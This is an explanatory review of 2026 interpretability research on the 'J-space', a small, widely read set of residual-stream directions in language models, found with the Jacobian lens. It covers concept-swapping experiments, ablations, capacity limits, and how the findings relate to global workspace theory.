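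## Is there a small part of the stream that is read more widely than the rest?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report that a small part of the residual stream, which they call the J-space, carries the concepts a model can talk about and reason with. Their main evidence comes from changing a concept inside a running model, usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checking which of its answers change, whereas the communication map of GPT-2 came mostly from weights.

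### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction in the stream for every token in the vocabulary. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely to say the token, now or later.

Suppose we add a small vector to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, so the final vectors at that position and later ones change slightly too. If the added vector is small enough, the effect is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions:

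∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t′ is the position where we measure the effect. The matrix is d × d, because each of the d numbers at layer ℓ can affect each of the d numbers at the end.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Take a direction that stands for France. In a prompt that asks for a capital city, strengthening it might mainly raise the score of "Paris", while in a prompt that asks for a language it might mainly raise "French". A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up what a direction stands for with how that prompt uses it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

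J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

Effects that are specific to one prompt should largely average out. What remains is the direction's general tendency to make the model say "France".

If u is the direction from which the unembedding reads a token's score, the J-lens vector for that token is

v = J(ℓ)ᵀu

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, v is the direction that raises the token's score most steeply on average. Suppose the stream has two numbers and the unembedding reads "spider" from only the first, so u = (1, 0). If the first row of J(ℓ) is (0.2, 0.9), then v = (0.2, 0.9). At layer ℓ, the disposition to say "spider" therefore depends mostly on the second number, even though the final score depends only on the first.

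To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, which produces a ranked list of tokens. This goes beyond what the theory justifies, because a derivative describes small changes and the lens applies it to the whole vector. A top-ranked token is a good guess about what the activation does, but experimenters still have to test that guess by changing the activation.

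The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, so in the example above it would read "spider" from the wrong number. *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens with the J-lens in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

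Another method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Researchers train it to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" well before the last layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three methods on six sets of prompts where they knew which unstated concept the model had to infer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably on every set, and averaging over only ten prompts was enough for it to beat the other two. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because the directions that best predict an answer may not be the ones the model uses to reach it.

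### The J-space is not a subspace

A model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors together can therefore span the whole stream, and any activation at all is some combination of them. To pick out a small part of the stream, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors, and only with positive weights:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

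They usually set k to at most 25, roughly the number of J-lens vectors they found meaningfully active at one time. The J-space of a layer is the set of all points of this form.

For any 25 tokens, the positive combinations of their J-lens vectors fill a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. It isn't a linear subspace, because adding two of its points can produce a point outside it. If one point uses 25 tokens and another uses 25 different ones, their sum generally needs 50. To remove the J-space, an experimenter therefore has to work out which J-lens vectors are active in each activation, and can't just delete a fixed set of dimensions, as in the test that removed two dimensions from GPT-2's stream. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, which a search algorithm finds approximately. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the activation.

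The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance of Claude's activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Similarly, among sparse autoencoder latents, excluding those that merely trigger the next word, at most about 15% at any layer line up with a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others do bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

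The lens shows useful content in the J-space only in the workspace layers, which run from about 38 to 92 if we number Claude's layers from 0 to 100. In these layers, the same concept often stays at the top of the lens's list over many neighbouring positions. The lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers and mostly the next token in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the early layers lack useful content or the lens fails to read it.

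The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token. For "photosynthesis" it shows only the fragment "phot". The team built a variant, the template lens, by averaging activations just before the model outputs a given word. Swapping this lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for fragments of the names could not do this. If the model has a widely read workspace, the J-space only approximates it.

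### What the lens favours

An average of many Jacobians may resemble none of them, so it isn't obvious what the J-lens measures. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the size of the average effect of a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. It is large if the change grows from layer to layer or lasts over many positions. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, and the context coherence, ρ_c, are both between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is high if the effect has the same direction at different distances along the text, and context coherence is high if the effect is the same in different contexts.

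Suppose one direction raises a score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while a second direction always raises it by 1. The first has the larger magnitude, but its effects average to zero, so its context coherence is 0 and the lens gives weight only to the second. For the same reason, the lens should give more weight to a text's topic, which affects many words in a similar way, than to the current word's part of speech.

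Each token's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions with the largest products. A direction gets more weight the more closely its effect aligns with the token's unembedding vector.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that had to predict the output of a random process with three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in order of persistence. When they differed in how fast they moved through a cycle of states, it ranked the steadiest first in all but one case. A third experiment, on context coherence, also gave the predicted order, although the coherences measured in the transformers differed from those the theory predicted. These were toy models, so the tests don't establish how much each factor matters in Claude.

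The method selects directions whose effects are large, lasting and similar across contexts, so J-space content is persistent and widely used partly because of how researchers look for it. These criteria don't explain the J-space's small share of the variance, since the paper proves that a direction favoured by the lens can explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance. The limit of 25 vectors does, however, help to keep that share low.

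Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier account in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They proved that if activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the average final vector at later positions. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from normal, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this causes an error, and find that the error shrinks towards the last layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

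They also found that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs improved the lens. The expected concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. So a lens that averages over the whole text mostly describes what happens at a few influential positions.

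### From spider to ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the stream, the model answered "6".

The swap first works out how much of each J-lens vector the activation h contains. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the two amounts are

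c = V⁺h

The experimenter exchanges the two entries of c to get c′ and writes the difference back into the stream:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

For instance, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the stream (4.3, 0.4, 7). The stream then contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", because

4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.3, 0.4, 0)

Swapping the amounts changes this part to (2.9, 3.2, 0), so the whole stream becomes (2.9, 3.2, 7). The third number stays the same because both vectors have a zero in that position. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. A simple dot product would have given 2.9 as the amount of "ant" before the swap, mostly because of the large amount of "spider".

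The researchers make this swap at every position and let the model continue. Later components then read "ant" instead of "spider" and retrieve the number of legs an ant has.

The same method worked on many other prompts with one unspoken step. In a set of 50, when the intermediate concept was replaced with a random one of the same kind, the model's top answer matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

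Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping answers, such as "8" and "6", so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. If swapping the animals worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Other examples involve planning and translation. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" before the model began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. For a Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

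### Splitting a concept in two

These swaps show that J-lens directions matter, but other directions that represent the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived vectors for concepts without the lens, split each into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

In the first experiment, on verbal report, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for soccer, the researchers recorded the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

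The second experiment used 90 two-step questions. Each concept's vector came from the average activation over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The vector's J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, held about 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that matched the new concept came first.

| What the researchers swapped | Success in report | Success in two-step reasoning |
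|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept into the J-space. This removed most of the remaining effect, so the rest of the vector evidently influences the answer mainly by changing what later layers put in the J-space.

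The result for reporting follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The reasoning experiment is stronger evidence, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept and must use it in a further step.

In the report experiment, the researchers also scaled every edit to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so scaling made it much stronger than usual. The comparison shows which directions have more effect at equal strength, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in ordinary use. The spider swap avoids this problem because it only exchanges amounts already present in the stream.

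### One concept, several readers

A concept can be important for one task without being broadcast. To test how widely a concept is read, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts that needed different facts about the same thing. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent.

The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions with 12 possible swaps per question, for 192 trials in total. The matching answer came first in 76 trials. When the researchers doubled the strength of the swap, it came first in 101.

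At ordinary strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps never worked. Month and animal swaps together worked in 34 of 96 trials, and most of those successes were with months. A swap was more likely to work if the original concept had been strongly present along its J-lens vector. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

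Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit could have changed at most one answer if each type of question used its own representation of the country. The results for countries support a shared representation. But each trial used only one question, so the experiment shows that several functions can read the same direction, but not that they all do so in a single pass. The evidence of sharing is much weaker for the other categories.

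### Amplification in the MLP blocks

The model's weights offer a second test of reach. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of length 1 into the next MLP block and measured the length of its output. They divided this by the typical result for a random direction:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(random direction)‖

The gain for J-lens vectors was close to 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again near the end. The gain for the output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer stayed near 1 throughout. Among a sparse autoencoder's latents, those most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain. Their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors in the early workspace layers, so these latents may be closer to what the model broadcasts.

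High gain could come from a few very sensitive neurons instead of many readers. But a separate analysis of individual neurons found that J-space directions connect more strongly and more broadly than other directions. According to Anthropic, they connect to about a hundred times as many components in some parts of the network.

Like the communication map, these measurements are limited because a connection in the weights may carry nothing in practice. The MLP test also presents each direction alone, while in normal use a block receives it mixed with everything else in the stream. The J-lens tends to select directions that grow across layers, so we should expect some extra amplification. But the method doesn't guarantee amplification, because the J-lens vectors it produces in the early layers have a gain of only about 1.

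### Heads that relay the J-space

Only attention heads can carry J-space content from one position to another, and a few of them seem to specialise in this.

Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the workspace layers on how strongly it amplifies the J-lens vectors it copies, and on how well it preserves them, so that "spider" comes out as "spider". They ranked the heads on both scores, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and kept the top 1%. These relay heads, which the paper calls broadcast heads, lie mostly in the first half of the workspace layers.

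The same search, run on other kinds of directions, found no comparable relay heads. One control used a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which kept all the angles between them unchanged. The best heads for the rotated vectors scored much lower, so the relay heads must be tuned to the J-lens directions themselves and not only to their arrangement.

Removing the relay heads disrupted the J-space more than the model's output. At the layers where the effect was greatest, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

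Removing the relay heads had a much larger effect on behaviour in a test of introspection. The researchers told the model that they might plant a thought in its activations, added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message, and asked what it had detected. The model normally named the planted concept at a rate of 0.54, but this fell to 0.09 without the relay heads. Removing random heads didn't reduce the rate.

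In this test, the concept enters at one set of positions and the model has to name it at another, so some heads must carry it across. The large drop from removing 1% of the heads means that reports depend on a narrow set of routes. The relay heads would be a bottleneck if their capacity also limited what got through, but the experiment couldn't test this because it planted only one concept at a time.

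### What bypasses the J-space

Most of what a language model does apparently needs little from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped the language in the J-space while the model read a question. When "French" replaced "Spanish", the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a sentence in another language interrupted the text.

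The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks. So a concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task, and only an intervention can show whether it has an effect. The model must also represent the language somewhere else, in a form that the swap doesn't change.

In another experiment, the model continued a text that had line breaks at a regular width. It kept to that width, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping any J-space count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

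The line's length was available to the model in every version of this task, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it for something unusual. Instructions can also bring a concept into the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for Python code that ignored the J-space barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

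To test what the model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the damage wouldn't come just from deleting the answer. On two-step questions that the intact model answered almost perfectly, the heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the model often produced a generic continuation. For example, it could no longer use a botanist's nationality to predict the text about a species named by that botanist.

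The team then tried 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on answering MMLU multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, or judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on multi-step reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

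The tasks that survived and those that suffered don't divide neatly into routine and reasoning. Trivia questions often need only one fact, and language models have had a lot of practice at translation. The tasks that survived mostly ask the model to choose among given options or find something in the text, while many of those that suffered require it to produce new text. The ablation spared only the most likely next tokens, so it could still have removed words that the model was planning to use later in a sentence. Some of the damage to longer answers may have come from losing these words rather than from a loss of reasoning.

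The model also uses the J-space differently at different depths. In one test, a sentence implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing "France" from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say it, whatever the question. When "France" was removed from the early workspace layers, the model could still name the country, but when asked for any other country, it mistakenly said "France" about five times as often. The model apparently needs the concept in the early layers to avoid giving it as an answer.

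Ablating the J-space did much less damage on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The written steps become part of the text, where attention can retrieve them, so the model doesn't have to hold every intermediate result in its J-space.

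## Do contents compete for room?

Language models get worse at picking the right item from a list as the list grows, even though attention lets them retrieve any earlier word. In GPT-2 small, *Talking Heads* traced part of the problem to a channel between attention heads that is only three dimensions wide. This is an early result in a very small model, but it shows step by step how contents can compete for limited space.

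### Crowding in GPT-2

The researchers used prompts that list several things to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order. For example, after "I need a cup, a pear and a leash. First I'll buy the leash, then the cup and then the", the model should answer "pear".

GPT-2 small relies on a mover head, which copies a word from earlier in the text into the output. Four heads in earlier layers, called inhibition heads, attend to the repeated objects and steer the mover head away from them. The same heads steer the mover head away from the repeated name in the task about Ana and Ben.

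To find out what the inhibition heads send, the researchers split each head's output into 64 components that each write along a single direction. One or two components carried most of the signal. On prompts with two names, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its main direction. Large positive multiples made the mover head avoid the name in one position, and large negative multiples the name in the other, whatever the names were. The signal therefore encodes an item's place in the list rather than the item itself.

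A single direction wasn't enough for longer lists, because varying it only moved the mover head's attention between the first and last objects. The researchers then varied the main directions of three inhibition heads together, trying 21 strengths for each, or 9,261 combinations. This three-dimensional space was divided into regions, one for each place in the list. The regions got smaller with every added object and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

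Finally, the researchers set the signal to a point in the region that matched the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. GPT-2 uses the channel poorly, since choosing a better point helps so much. The channel also seems too small, because accuracy still falls with longer lists even when the researchers choose the point. However, other parts of the model may cause some of the remaining errors.

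This bottleneck is in a channel between a few heads. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the full vector may still have had plenty of room.

### Lists in larger models

Larger models also do worse on longer lists, but their accuracy falls more slowly. In the same paper, Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects. The researchers found a similar inhibition head in Pythia-160M, but they tested the larger models only for accuracy, so we don't know whether the same mechanism limits them.

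In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One prompt said what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and asked what Tim loves. A second prompt rearranged the pairs so that Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last position of the second prompt into the first prompt, just before the model retrieved its answer.

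The resulting answer shows what the copied vector contained. The model should answer "jam" if the vector referred to the second place, "ale" if it referred to Ann, and "pie" if it pointed directly to "pie".

In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the models relied mainly on place for items near the beginning and end. In the middle, place alone determined only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and many of its other answers were items close to the indicated place. The model compensated with the other two signals, which were much more precise. A formula combining all three signals matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only the exact place scored 0.44, worse than treating all items as equally likely.

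The signal for place also blurs in larger models, but they have other ways to find the item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole vector, so their experiment can't show whether place again occupies only a few dimensions. Long stretches of filler text blurred the signal further, which means the number of items isn't the only cause.

### Interference, displacement and selection

A model can lose access to an item for several reasons that look alike in its behaviour. One is interference, where the item is still in the vector but other contents make it harder to read. The errors in the list experiments fit this description because the models often confused neighbouring places and the confusion grew gradually.

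Displacement means that a new content removes an old one or keeps it from having any effect. Global workspace theory predicts displacement, which should make the loss of the old content sudden rather than gradual.

Learned selection can leave an item out of the residual stream even when there is room for it, because heads and neurons may learn in training to pass on only what the task requires. One way to detect selection is to change only the instructions. If the item then appears, the model had room for it.

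### Twenty-five directions

To measure how much the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reconstructs each activation by adding J-lens vectors one at a time. It stops when the next vector improves the reconstruction no more than a vector chosen from an equally large set of random directions would. The median number of vectors is close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varies with the context. These vectors make up the J-space part of the activation, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

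The count of 25 describes typical use, not a limit on capacity, so there may be room for more. The 10% is not a capacity limit either, because it compares the J-space with the rest of the vector and would be small even for a half-empty J-space if the rest were large.

The 25 directions also amount to fewer than 25 ideas. The J-lens has a separate vector for each token, including "limit", "Limit" and "limits", so a single concept can activate several vectors. Related words appear together too. When Claude had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

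Dehaene and Naccache (2026) make the same point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work. By most estimates, human working memory usually holds three or four items, so 25 would be a lot. But several directions may describe different aspects of one object or scene, and they suggest that the whole set may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate contents.

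### Reading a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues then counted words instead of directions. They gave Claude lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma. The number stayed the same as the list went on, because older words dropped out as new ones came in. At layer 79 alone (on the scale from 0 to 100), only one or two were present. Different layers can evidently hold different words at the same position, which raises the total.

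When all the words belonged to one category, almost all 80 were present after Claude had read only the first few. Claude can't have been recalling the words it hadn't read yet. It was representing the category, and the lens showed this as many category members. Only 25 tokens can rank in the top 25 at one layer, so the full set can appear only when the count combines several layers.

In another version, the category changed partway through. After eight animals and one colour, colours dominated the lens and most of the animals were gone. In lists of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block and faded within a few words of the next block's start. Within a block, a word could remain present long after Claude had read it, so old words faded when the subject changed, not simply because time had passed.

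The architecture suggests another explanation for this apparent displacement. Each comma has its own residual stream, which starts with little more than the comma itself. "Shark" is in that stream only if attention heads copy it there, so it can be absent without having been displaced. The streams at earlier positions don't change, and their keys and values stay in the cache. If a word is missing at a later comma, the heads either didn't copy it or copied it in a form the lens doesn't show.

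The heads may have skipped the older words because Claude was only reading the lists. Older words in a random list help little in predicting the next one, while the current category helps a lot. The result would be stronger evidence of limited room if Claude still showed only six words when it had to keep all of them available for a later question.

The lens may also make the selection look stricter than it is. Ostrow and colleagues showed that it favours directions with lasting, consistent effects, so a category should rank above a single word from earlier in the list. Training a probe to detect whether "shark" had occurred could show whether the word was missing from the vector or only ranked low by the lens.

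Interference across the full width of the stream is unlikely to explain such small numbers, because it should still leave about 30 features readable at a width of 4,096.

### What the task lets in

Instructions clearly affect what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. As Claude wrote the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token in several layers. Without any instruction, such concepts almost never appeared.

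Mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it made this only slightly more common. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out. But the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. Claude can therefore keep some concepts out, but not reliably.

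A question can have the same effect without naming the concept. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, Claude correctly chose an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. When Claude was asked what part of speech came next, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude must have used the grammatical information in both cases, but its name entered the J-space only in the second. A lack of room can't explain the difference, because the passage was identical.

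*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can learn to select information. The researchers trained tiny models, with two layers of two heads each and no MLP blocks, on a memory task from psychology. Each step gives the model a symbol, one of two registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model must output whether the symbol matches the last one stored in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one.

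The models learned to encode the instruction in the keys. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced the key of a stored symbol with one for an ignored symbol, attention moved away from that symbol every time. The queries determined which register the model read from. An ignored symbol was still in the context, but later positions hardly attended to it.

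This selection appeared only when the task required it. When each register and the "ignore" instruction had its own set of symbols, the models learned a shortcut instead of a general rule for storing and reading.

Adding a third register reduced accuracy to 95.4%, and training for twice as long didn't help. With two registers, a quarter of the models were perfect and the rest averaged 97.7%. Memory can't have been the problem, because the whole sequence stayed available to attention. Soni and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning where to put each item and when to read it. Models that had first mastered two registers learned the three-register task much faster, which supports this explanation.

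These models are far simpler than Claude, and the study didn't test for anything like a J-space. But it shows that a transformer can behave as if it had only a few memory slots even when it has plenty of storage. If the J-space holds only a few items, the cause could be similar.

### Two tasks at once

The word lists didn't require Claude to do anything with the words, so Gurnee and colleagues gave it two mental tasks while it copied the sentence about the painting.

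When Claude had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token. When a word for one was among the top ten in the lens, a word for the other was too in 46% of cases. To measure how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers gave each task in a separate prompt and compared the same tokens. The rate was 53%, so the two concepts barely interfered with each other.

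The result was different when Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. The fruit and the answer appeared at the same token in only 9% of cases, compared with the 29% expected by chance. In one example, fruit words appeared in the middle of "crookedly" and the answer at the next word, "on". Claude seems to have handled the two tasks at different positions.

This arrangement interfered most with the calculation. When Claude only had to calculate, the answer reached the lens's top five at some point in the sentence in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when Claude also had to think about a concept. Claude never had to state the answer, so we don't know how often it would have been wrong.

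This is the best evidence so far that contents exclude one another in the J-space, but the number of contents can't be the reason, because two concepts fit together easily. A calculation may need the same heads and neurons that keep a concept active, or it may need several steps that other contents would disturb. Claude may also have learned to put such tasks at different positions because it has plenty of them. The experiment shows that the two contents occur at different tokens, but not whether one would push the other out if both had to be at the same token.

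### Choosing between two countries

Global workspace theory also predicts that an ambiguous input ends up as one interpretation or the other, with nothing in between. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings, and α sets the share of country A. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between its values for pure B and pure A.

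In the early layers, this position followed the blend smoothly, so a mixture of 30% A produced an activation about 30% of the way to A. From about layer 38, where the workspace layers begin, the activation stayed close to one end and switched sharply to the other when α passed a threshold.

The researchers compared activations across sentences for blends at the threshold. In early layers, most activations were near the midpoint between the two countries. About halfway through the model, the J-space part of most activations had moved close to one country, while much of the rest of the vector was still between the two. Deeper in the workspace layers, both parts were close to one country in most sentences.

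Claude therefore resolves the ambiguity, and the J-space part does so somewhat earlier than the rest. But the change is less sudden than the figure of 38 suggests, because most of the sharpening happens between layers 21 and 42. The sharpening also occurs outside the J-space.

Ordinary amplification could produce the same pattern without a gate or a shortage of space. If each of ten layers multiplied the difference between two readings by 1.5, a lead of 1% would grow to 58%.

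Choosing one country also doesn't show that two wouldn't fit. The sentence has a place for only one, so a model with unlimited room would still have to settle on one. When the instructions called for two concepts, Claude could represent both. The blending experiment is evidence that interpretations of one input compete, but not that they compete for room.

### Tests for all-or-none entry

Dehaene and Naccache proposed three tests in their commentary, which they first drafted before seeing the blending and two-task results. The first test is to show the same picture at different levels of contrast to a model that can process images. The response in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast. If entry to the J-space is all-or-none, the picture's content should be absent from the J-space below some level of contrast and fully present above it.

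The second test uses pictures at that threshold. The J-space should then contain the content on some runs and not on others, with few cases in between. The third test has the model hold two concepts at once and checks whether one hinders the other, as happens when people try to do two demanding things at the same time.

In the later experiments, the blended countries produced two clear groups of outcomes, and the arithmetic task showed moderate interference between tasks. Dehaene and Naccache accept these results as signs of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

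The contrast test remains open, because blending changes the balance between two contents, not the strength of one. The threshold test also needs some adjustment for a language model, because a person can respond differently to the same faint image at different times, but a transformer given identical input normally computes the same activations. The variation in the country experiment came from different sentences. Adding a little random noise to the input would be closer to the original proposal.

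In a related measurement, Rahbar (2026, *The Ignition Index*) trained probes at every layer of 11 open models to detect properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then measured how steeply the probes' accuracy rose with depth. The rise was steeper in transformers than in state-space models, with average scores of 130 and 69. Rahbar had predicted a steeper rise with clearer inputs and larger models, but neither prediction held consistently.

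This doesn't test all-or-none entry, because a property can become readable abruptly at one layer even if its strength there rises smoothly with the strength of the input. The scores are also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, a score of 130 means most of the rise happens within 0.03 layers, which measurements taken once per layer can't resolve.

Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified how content gets into the J-space, although the effects of instructions suggest something like human attention. One clue comes from the weights, where neurons that write along J-space directions are most common in the late workspace layers and neurons that read them are most common in the early ones. But this doesn't show which neurons determine whether a concept enters, or whether their effect depends on what is already there.

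Researchers could test the second point by adding a concept to the stream at the token where Claude is doing arithmetic and gradually increasing its strength. If the answer became steadily harder to read, interference would be the likely cause. If it vanished at some threshold, displacement would be more likely. If the answer stayed readable, Claude's separation of the two tasks would probably be learned selection.

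## Is this a global workspace, and does the finding hold in other models?

Most of the evidence about the J-space comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic hasn't published. Researchers have since applied the J-lens to open models and confirmed parts of the finding. There is less agreement about whether to call the J-space a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and contents compete to enter it. A model could make good use of a few concepts that many of its components read without having such a workspace.

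### The position before 2026

In 2023, Butlin and colleagues turned global workspace theory into conditions for AI systems. Butlin and Long later restated these conditions with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett in one of three reviews that Anthropic invited and published together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The other two are by Dehaene and Naccache and by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Butlin, Long, Shiller and Plunkett write that the theory requires specialised modules, limited capacity and broadcast to every module. It also requires the workspace's current contents to influence what enters next.

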